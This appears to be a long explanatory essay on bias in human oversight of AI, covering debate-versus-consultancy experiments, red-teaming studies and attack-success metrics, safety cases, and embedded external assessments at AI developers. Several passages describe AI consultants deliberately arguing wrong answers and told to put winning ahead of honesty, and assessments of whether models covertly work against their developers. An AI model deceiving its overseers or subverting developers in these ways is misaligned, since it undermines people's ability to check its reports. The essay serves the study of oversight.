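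In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, the arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong. Overall, people who had read the arguments reached a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, which was not a significant gain. The model got only one question in four wrong, so a benefit limited to those questions is easy to miss in the overall figure. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the four-point gap would correspond to 16 points on the ones the model got wrong.

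People seem to have had some sense of when to doubt the model. They moved towards its answer by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. In 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, the participant ended up with the right one. The researchers read these 72 conversations and found that in 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

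People in the study often deferred to the AI and showed little obvious attachment to their first answers. But they had little reason to keep those answers, which were right only 60% of the time even when people felt they were doing more than guessing.

### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People had better tools in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

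The list didn't help. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Experts examined the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction. The list made people trust GPT-4 less when it was right, but not when it was wrong.

Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues quote one person who wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

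A person can reasonably become more confident in an AI's answer after searching for contradictions and finding none. Suppose she thinks the answer has a 75% chance of being right, and her searches turn up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding nothing is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if the answer is right, so her confidence should rise to 82%, even if the answer is wrong. If she finds a contradiction, her confidence should fall to 43%. Her average confidence across all wrong answers would be 66%, below the 75% she started with.

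People who judge the strength of their evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they do research. The freelancers gained confidence in them, which suggests bias. Recchia and colleagues call it confirmation bias. The belief the freelancers were confirming was probably that the AI is usually right, rather than their own first guess.

Two other explanations are possible. GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and the websites people found may have been misleading on the same points, since the model had learned from similar text. People may also have overestimated their chances of recognising a mistake in an unfamiliar field, which would be an error about their own abilities rather than a preference for evidence that agrees with the AI.

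Financial incentives don't seem to have solved the problem, though Park and colleagues had speculated that incentives might help people use contrary evidence. The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose during their research. The first study had offered some participants a £6 bonus, with no significant effect, but this was a poor test because the bonus depended on whether another AI became more accurate by imitating the participant's questions, and nobody earned it.

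Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. But their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answer brings people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which helps weak participants and holds back strong ones. But the researchers recruited these ten separately, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

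### How a team can win without checking anything

These results conflict with an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either did alone, and who suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of fact, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. This suggests a simple strategy of giving your own answer when you know it and otherwise accepting the model's.

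Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows the answer to 30 and guesses the other 70, so she gets about 48 right. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the rest. If she answers the 30 herself and copies the model on the other 70, she gets 30 + 42 = 72 right. That is more than either would get alone, and she can do it without noticing a mistake in the model's reasoning. Her advantage over the model will shrink as models get more of those 30 questions right.

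The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On a reading task where people didn't have time to finish the story, and so rarely knew the answer themselves, the number of messages didn't predict accuracy.

### Believers, sceptics and COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each participant judged several specific claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Participants first answered "true" or "false" and rated their confidence. They then questioned either one AI or two opposing AIs over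 three rounds, and answered again.

All the AIs were copies of GPT-4o. The researchers gave them both reliable and misleading sources to cite and told them to put winning ahead of complete honesty. The lone consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a debate | 64% → 71% | 62% → 69% |
| Before and after a consultancy | 63% → 56% | 59% → 64% |

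Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's summary instead compares final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, which gives a much larger difference for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). The mainstream difference is large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

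Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges. A general belief that masks work may even mislead someone judging a claim that one kind of mask works poorly. So debate helped people whose general views were wrong, but those views hadn't put them at a large disadvantage to begin with.

The consultancy sessions are more useful for separating loyalty from deference, because the consultant sometimes argued for the judge's first answer and sometimes against it:

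| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

Judges abandoned their first answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it, compared with 14% of those in which the consultant agreed with it. They gave way to disagreement more often than not, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggers resistance.

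Judges switched to the consultant's answer more often when it was right (75% of the time) than when it was wrong (51%). Their accuracy still fell in the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, because they had started those sessions with more right answers than wrong ones. They abandoned about 71 right answers and 62 wrong ones.

Mainstream judges were more easily misled than sceptics. They gave up a right answer in 61% of the sessions where the consultant argued against it, compared with 39% for sceptics. When the consultant was right, sceptics were nearly as willing to give up a wrong answer, doing so in 72% of sessions, compared with 78% for mainstream judges. Distrust seems to have protected the sceptics here without making them much more stubborn, although each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions.

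The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness because the researchers did not assign judges at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers. Debate could have looked better because these judges had already practiced or because of how they were chosen. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than the whole group's had been, but the selection could still matter because thoughtful people may gain more from hearing two sides.

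### Debate about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so practice could not affect their judgments. The five experiments included 507 people, and the topics were ten technologies or discoveries that few people know well.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it gave up on research into them. After rating their confidence in the second choice, they read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and made that choice again. In the consultancy experiment, instead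 of reading a debate, participants questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two specific statements, whether or not it was correct.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After the debate, 19 people had switched from a wrong answer to a right one and four had switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement. In the consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. People in the consultancy became much more confident but not more accurate.

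The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weaker than the evidence for improvement after debate. The debate group started ten points lower, and even random changes of mind would have moved it up towards 50%, though they would also have produced many more than the four observed switches from right to wrong. The two groups' changes differ by 19 points, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 36 points.

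After reading the debate, people whose general belief was wrong improved most, from 20% to 44% correct, but they were still wrong more often than right. People whose general belief was right went from 62% to 70%. With only 45 and 47 people in the two groups, neither improvement was significant by itself after Carro and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. So debate probably corrects some wrong beliefs, but many people will still hold theirs afterwards.

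If loyalty to a first answer makes people reluctant to change it, those who were less sure of theirs should change more readily and so gain more from the debate. Their accuracy rose by about four points more than confident people's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Rahman's experiment, judges were more likely to keep right answers after debates than after consultancies at every level of initial confidence.

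Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one aspect of a technology and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the original question. This improvement is encouraging but could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, partly because these people did about as well as those who answered the original question again. That comparison is too imprecise to support their suggestion, since a true difference of 13 points in either direction would fit the data.

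### Does a panel do better than one judge?

An organisation could also ask several people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and used each group's majority answer, though the members never met. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

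In a separate experiment, people read the debate and then discussed the question in a chat room. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion. Voting improved accuracy more than debate and discussion together, but simple majorities and people who had discussed the question ended up almost equally accurate.

The larger improvement from voting may be mostly arithmetic. If each of three people is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

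p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if their accuracy is above 50%, and less accurate if it is below 50%. Individuals in the voting groups improved by 13 points. If they went from 45% to 58%, for example, the majority would go from 43% to 62%, almost exactly the observed result. Voting would then lower the group's score before the debate and raise it afterward, even if it changed no one's mind.

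The panel's accuracy also depends on what its members believed at the start. When most members started with the right general belief, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate. When most started with the wrong one, it was right only 42% of the time. A shared prior distorted the pooled ratings of Nadia and her nine colleagues in the same way. Discussion and voting can't replace a panel of three people who don't all believe the same thing, though they are easier to arrange.

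Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably help. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold the wrong general belief and others the right one. In panels of three copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% when the judges had to reach a consensus. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In Rahman's study, single AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. The choice of models and how much they already know seem to matter more than whether the judges are human.

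### Why the experiments disagree

| | Recchia and colleagues, first study | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Law, medicine, Lojban | COVID-19 | Unfamiliar technology |
| AI | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| How often a lone adviser was right | 75% | About half the time | Assigned to either side |
| Final accuracy with a lone adviser | 69% | 60% | 49% |
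| Final accuracy after hearing both sides | 73% | 70% | 58% |

In all three studies, final accuracy was higher when people heard both sides, but a lone adviser was much harder to beat in Recchia's. Someone who always believes the lone adviser will be right 75% of the time in Recchia's study and about half the time in the other two. Rahman and Carro deliberately made deference useless so that they could test responses to good and bad advice equally often. Real chatbots usually give the answer best supported by the information they have, so Recchia's version is closer to everyday use. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any oversight method had beaten human judges advised by a frontier model that chose its own answer.

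The studies also differed in how they presented both sides. Recchia's participants read one argument for each option and then talked at length to a single model, which could draw them back to its own answer. Rahman's and Carro's judges heard three rounds in which each side could reply to the other. The debaters were also stronger models, which may be better at exposing a false claim.

It was easier to recover from a mistake on some questions than on others. In the supersonic debate, one side could mention Concorde, a passenger jet that many readers would recognise. Readers would find nothing as familiar in a lawyer's argument about hearsay or a sentence in Lojban.

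Stronger models than any of these are now in use, and it isn't obvious whether that helps or hurts judges. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, and so became less accurate when the consultant was wrong half the time. A stronger model that chooses its own answer will be right more often, which makes deferring to it more accurate on average but makes its remaining errors harder to catch. That may be a good tradeoff for everyday questions, but it is a bad one for a safety reviewer whose job is to find those errors, or for someone judging whether a model is telling the truth about its own aims.

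### Every judge answered first

In all these experiments, everyone had to give an answer before hearing from the AI, so none can show whether stating a belief made it harder to correct. Carro's judges might have gained more than 16 points if they hadn't been asked to choose first. They might also have gained less, if writing down an answer made them read the debate more carefully. Rahman's judges abandoned 60% of their contradicted answers, which rules out very strong loyalty to first answers in that setting, but we don't know how many they would have abandoned if they hadn't recorded them.

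The researchers needed first answers to measure improvement, but they could have asked only a random half of the judges for them. Those answers would have shown roughly where everyone started, and the other half could have served as a comparison group like the one in the reviewer-anchoring trial.

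## Do red-teamers and safety reviewers find what they expect?

The judges in the debate experiments had no stake in which answer was right, but red-teamers and safety reviewers often have a stake in what they find. A red-teamer's job is to make a model misbehave, so she succeeds when it does. A reviewer who works for the model's developer may expect the same model to pass, and her colleagues may be waiting to release it. If these incentives and expectations bias them, red-teamers probably report too many faults and reviewers too few.

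### Choosing tests and deciding when to stop

People tend to test for the faults they have already thought of. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks on language models from 324 crowdworkers. The researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. The instructions hadn't mentioned code because the researchers didn't want to limit the crowdworkers' creativity. A reviewer who expects a model to pass could leave the same gap by not testing for abilities she assumes it lacks.

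Expectations can also affect when people stop testing. Suppose Nadia is attacking model A and wrongly counts 2% of its harmless replies as harmful. Her chance of a false success is 2% if she tries once, but 33% if she keeps trying until something works, up to 20 times.

A reviewer is more likely to stop after a run of clean results. If the model passes all 100 of her tests, she may feel she has seen enough. But a model that fails 3% of the time would pass 100 tests in a row about one time in 20.

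The two errors differ in how easily someone else can find them. When a red-teamer gets a clearly dangerous answer, her motives hardly matter, because anyone can read the transcript. Her expectations matter more when people count her successes and use the totals to compare models. When a reviewer decides not to run a test, there is no transcript for anyone else to check.

### Attackers who graded their own attacks

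Ganguli and colleagues told crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. Before each attack, the workers wrote a short description of what they planned to try, which committed them to a plan but not to a prediction that it would work. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the researchers assigned models at random. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

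The workers most often gave their own attacks a score of 0, and they reported success in only about 35% of them. The researchers paid most workers per set of five conversations and the rest by the hour, so nobody earned more by claiming a success. Workers could still have overrated attacks that only partly worked.

To check the scores, the researchers had three other people rate each of 1,000 attacks. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

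kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among all four raters (the attacker and the three reviewers), it was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success (3 or 4) or failure. Among the three reviewers alone, it was 0.55 on this simpler measure.

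These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much the attackers' ratings differed from the reviewers'. Four raters make six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If chance agreement was about the same in every pair, the overall figure of 0.49 is the average of the reviewers' agreement with one another (0.55) and their agreement with the attackers, which must then be about 0.43. So attackers did see their own attacks somewhat differently than the reviewers did. But most of the disagreement would have remained without the attackers, because the reviewers often disagreed about attacks that none of them had made.

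Kappa also doesn't show who gave the higher scores. Here are two invented sets of 100 attacks, each scored by the attacker and one reviewer:

| | Disagreement in both directions | Disagreement in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Both call the attack a success | 28 | 26 |
| Only the attacker does | 12 | 24 |
| Only the reviewer does | 12 | 0 |
| Neither does | 48 | 50 |
| Kappa | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

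In the first set, the attacker and the reviewer each count 40 successes. In the second, the attacker counts 50 and the reviewer counts 26, but kappa is almost the same. As in the medical trials, agreement can hide a bias, so researchers have to compare average scores too.

Even the second pattern wouldn't prove that attackers are biased towards their own attacks. Nadia may have a looser standard and count any rude reply as harmful, whoever provoked it. A researcher could check by asking her to score strangers' attacks. If she scores those just as generously, commitment to her own attack doesn't explain her scores.

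A red-teamer may know something the reviewer doesn't, such as why an innocent-looking reply was what she was after. Showing the reviewer her plan would help the reviewer understand this, but saying that she thinks the attack worked would pass on her expectation. Sometimes neither of them knows enough to judge the reply. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers had the expertise to judge replies about chemistry or weapons.

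One of the study's main results depended on the measure used. The attackers' own scores showed no clear relationship between a model's size and how easy it was to attack, but models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew when an automated preference model did the scoring. The automated scores aren't a fully independent check, because the preference model learned from the attackers' choices of the more harmful of two replies at each turn of the conversation.

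About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, so their habits could have shaped both measures. Ganguli and colleagues found that adjusting for these workers and for differences in skill didn't significantly change their main results.

### What counts as a successful attack?

Researchers have since paid more attention to standards than to attackers' motives. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the criterion a study intends to apply, such as a company's policy on harmful content, and the judge who applies it, which may be a person or a program. Readers want to know whether the criterion was met, but a study records the judge's decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which model is safer, or which attack works better, fail because the success rates being compared measure different things. They liken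 this to comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another.

Red teams can report different success rates because they count attempts differently. An attack that works 5% of the time will work at least once in 20 tries about 64% of the time. One team could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model without either being biased.

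The November 2026 review of 76 red-teaming papers, *What Counts as Attack Success?*, shows how rarely researchers settle such questions themselves. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. The review also applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older open models, after an attack on each. Measured success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the evaluators gave opposite impressions of which model was weaker:

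| Judged by | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation mostly made the opposite error, flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Only OpenAI Moderation's gap between the models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

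The evaluators are programs with no attack of their own to defend, so disagreement on this scale can arise without any prior commitment. But when this many responses are disputable, a human rater's prior commitment could also affect many verdicts. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator called successes, so about four fifths of the successes were disputable.

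A researcher who expects an attack to work could try several evaluators and keep the one that seems right to him, which would probably be the one that agrees with him. He could also choose the cutoff for counting an attack as a success. On one evaluator's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The review doesn't show that anyone chose an evaluator or a cutoff because it gave the result they expected.

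The review also separates whether the model did what the attacker asked from whether the output could hurt anyone, two questions that people easily confuse. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has arguably complied, but the joke is harmless. A red-teamer who has spent an hour getting a model to comply may ask the first question, while a reviewer deciding whether to release the model may ask the second. They could then disagree about many transcripts even if each applies their own standard fairly.

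### The case against safety cases

Developers who set out their evidence as a safety case begin with the conclusion that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, objected to this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She reasoned that people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. She wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm, and to start while they could still change the design.

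Her argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Someone writing a safety case can report every test truthfully and still have chosen the tests, interpreted the unclear results and decided when to stop looking with the conclusion in mind.

Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious design flaws. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards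 open and another 30% unclassified.

The assumption that the aircraft was safe is a clear example of a prior commitment. It was partly reasonable, since 30 years of flying is evidence of safety. But engineers had added the mid-air refuelling equipment only in 1982, so the earlier years were no evidence that refuelling was safe. The reviewers mistakenly applied a good record to a part of the system it didn't cover. AI developers could make the same mistake if they relied on a model's record as a chatbot when judging it as an agent that acts without supervision.

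The Nimrod accident doesn't show how much harm the assumption did. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, cost-cutting and poor management, any of which could have produced a bad safety case without confirmation bias. People also study safety cases much more closely when the aircraft has crashed, so we can't tell from one accident whether safety cases make accidents more likely.

### Can counter-arguments fix the problem?

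Defenders of safety cases reply that the problem is one-sided safety cases, and that writers can include the opposing arguments. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list reasons to doubt each claim and become more confident in it only as they eliminate those reasons. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would focus on what could go wrong.

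Eliminative argumentation is most vulnerable to an incomplete list of doubts. If a team lists ten doubts and removes eight, but an outsider would have added five harder ones, the team has dealt with only eight of fifteen. Someone who already believes the system is safe is less likely to think of those five.

The reply depends heavily on independent challenge, and the Nimrod case is discouraging. Haddon-Cave found that the project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had signed off work it hadn't properly checked. A reviewer's independence from the author doesn't help if the reviewer shares the author's assumption or doesn't check the work.

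No published experiment seems to have tested either side's claim directly. The debate experiments give some indirect support to the defenders. Someone who reads a safety case with no opposing argument is rather like a judge in a consultancy, and in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies. But those judges were members of the public assessing unfamiliar technology. The consultant also argued for an assigned answer, whereas engineers usually believe what they write in a safety case and are often right.

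A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant known faults in a system and ask some engineers to argue that it is safe, others to argue that it is unsafe, and the rest to argue that it is safe while listing doubts. They could then count how many planted faults each group found and how many nonexistent faults it reported. The second count matters because engineers looking for danger may develop a bias toward seeing it.

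### Outside reviewers at AI companies

AI developers are adopting safety cases while this dispute remains open. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and before release.

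Reviewing a model at several stages gives people more chances to stop it. It could also create prior commitments, because a team considering the public release may have already approved the model for staff use. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four outside organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess, including "Training did not incentivize subversion" and "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means working covertly against the developer's intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same subjects as open questions, such as whether training incentivises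 subversion.

Leveson would presumably prefer Apollo's version, which doesn't start from the conclusion that the models are safe. But a confident claim may prompt a sceptical assessor to try to refute it, and nobody has tested whether the wording affects what assessors find.

Outside assessors have no release schedule of their own to protect, but the developer's expectations can still influence them through what it lets them see. The clearest example is a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewers who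 rely only on a developer's report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't easily discover evidence the developer overlooked.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more extensive access for assessors, who will have six weeks with selected models, internal evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would help readers judge whether the limits shaped the findings.

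Critics think the limits are too tight. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". An employee with doubts may know of contrary evidence that the safety case omits.

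OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In September, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The arrangements fall short of that for now. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks.

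Some evidence suggests that outside challenge improves an argument even when it doesn't overturn the conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but judged the report's support for it inadequate. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. The inadequate support is consistent with confirmation bias, since an author who is sure of a conclusion may well stop collecting evidence too early, but an author who was short of time could produce the same report.

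### Just under two

The dispute over another part of the August report shows how hard it is to recognise bias in a single case. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed 2 overall.

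In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. They calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

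The public statement was consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure), the true value would have about a 44% chance of exceeding 2.

Anthropic's authors had considered the other reading and written it down in the private version, so they hadn't ignored the contrary evidence. They may have preferred the reading that left the threshold uncrossed, but they may instead have shortened the public sentence carelessly or trusted their own reasons for thinking the estimate too high. METR also had extensive other data from Anthropic when it published its review in November, some of which the authors may not have had in August. METR's staff may have expectations too, since their job is to look for risks.

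Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

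A long series of close calls would be more informative than one. If a developer's estimates fell near a threshold ten times, the developer might choose the reading that let it carry on as planned every time. Assuming that each reading was equally reasonable, chance would produce this result in only about one in a thousand such series. But the developer might have a consistent rule that a threshold counts as crossed only when the evidence is strong. Outsiders could tell such a rule from a bias only if the developer had written the rule down before seeing the estimates.

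## What do biased labels do to a reward model?

Biased preference labels can affect every answer a chatbot gives, because they shape the reward model used to train it, whereas a biased safety review affects one decision. Nobody has measured how much of the bias in real preference data comes from prior commitments, but we can calculate the effect of a commitment of a given size and look at how deliberately corrupted labels affect reward models.

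### Adding a commitment to the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each response a reward, a number standing for its quality, and makes the probability of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two equally good responses each get half the votes. Training starts from the recorded choices and looks for the rewards that make them most probable.

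Suppose A is better by 0.4. Raters then prefer A about 60% of the time, and a company with enough labels will recover the gap of 0.4. To add a prior commitment, subtract a term c for how strongly the rater leans towards B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B − c))

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models raters' biases towards features such as length with a term like this. If c is 0.6, a rater picks B about 65% of the time when the two responses are equally good.

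Careless errors work differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless annotator as someone who tosses a coin. If she does this for 40% of pairs, half of the tosses will match the answer she would have given anyway, so she reverses 20% of her labels. (They cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.) The formula for the resulting share of votes, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give in *When Human Preferences Flip*, is

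share for A = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of votes A would get without errors, and ε is the proportion of labels reversed. With p at 60% and ε at 20%, A gets 56% of the votes, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24.

| Raters | Votes for A | Fitted gap | Trained chatbot gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors or commitments | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |
| 20% of labels reversed at random | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
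| Half the raters committed to B | 52% | 0.10 | 73% |
| All the raters committed to B | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Random reversals shrink the gap between A and B, but they make B look better than A only if they affect more than half the labels. A shared commitment of 0.6 makes B look better once about two thirds of the raters have it.

The commitment does this while changing fewer labels. When every rater leans towards B, it changes about 15% of the votes on this pair, compared with 20% under random reversal. But all of its changes are from A to B, whereas random reversals mostly cancel out. The unblinded assessors' few errors in the medical trials also went in one direction.

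The last column shows how training can magnify a small gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the standard result that ideal training multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The table assumes a λ of 0.1 and a chatbot that initially gave A and B equally often. If the better response's share of the votes falls from 60% to 45%, the trained chatbot goes from nearly always giving that response to seldom giving it.

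The commitment of 0.6 is invented, and may be too large. The closest real figures are the ratios of odds ratios from the medical trials, which we can convert to this scale by taking logarithms. The 14% exaggeration that Pitre and colleagues found corresponds to a commitment of about 0.15, and the 36% that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found corresponds to about 0.45. If every rater had the smaller commitment, the gap of 0.4 would shrink to 0.25. If every rater had the larger one, the gap would slightly reverse. Results from doctors judging wounds may not apply to people judging chatbots, but these figures suggest that shared expectations are mostly a problem for close comparisons.

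A reward model also receives only the text of a response, not the name of the model that wrote it. A rater's commitment to model B can therefore affect the rewards only through a recognisable feature of B's writing, such as frequent bullet points. If B's writing had no such features, the commitment would act more like random error. In practice the reward model would probably learn to reward B's style, including in responses that B didn't write.

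### Why more raters don't help

Suppose a company asks many people about the same pair and goes with the majority. The chance that the majority picks A, the better response, is roughly:

| Raters | 25 raters | 1,001 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels reversed at random | 72% | over 99.9% |
| Half the raters committed to B | 60% | 94% |
| All the raters committed to B | 31% | under 0.1% |

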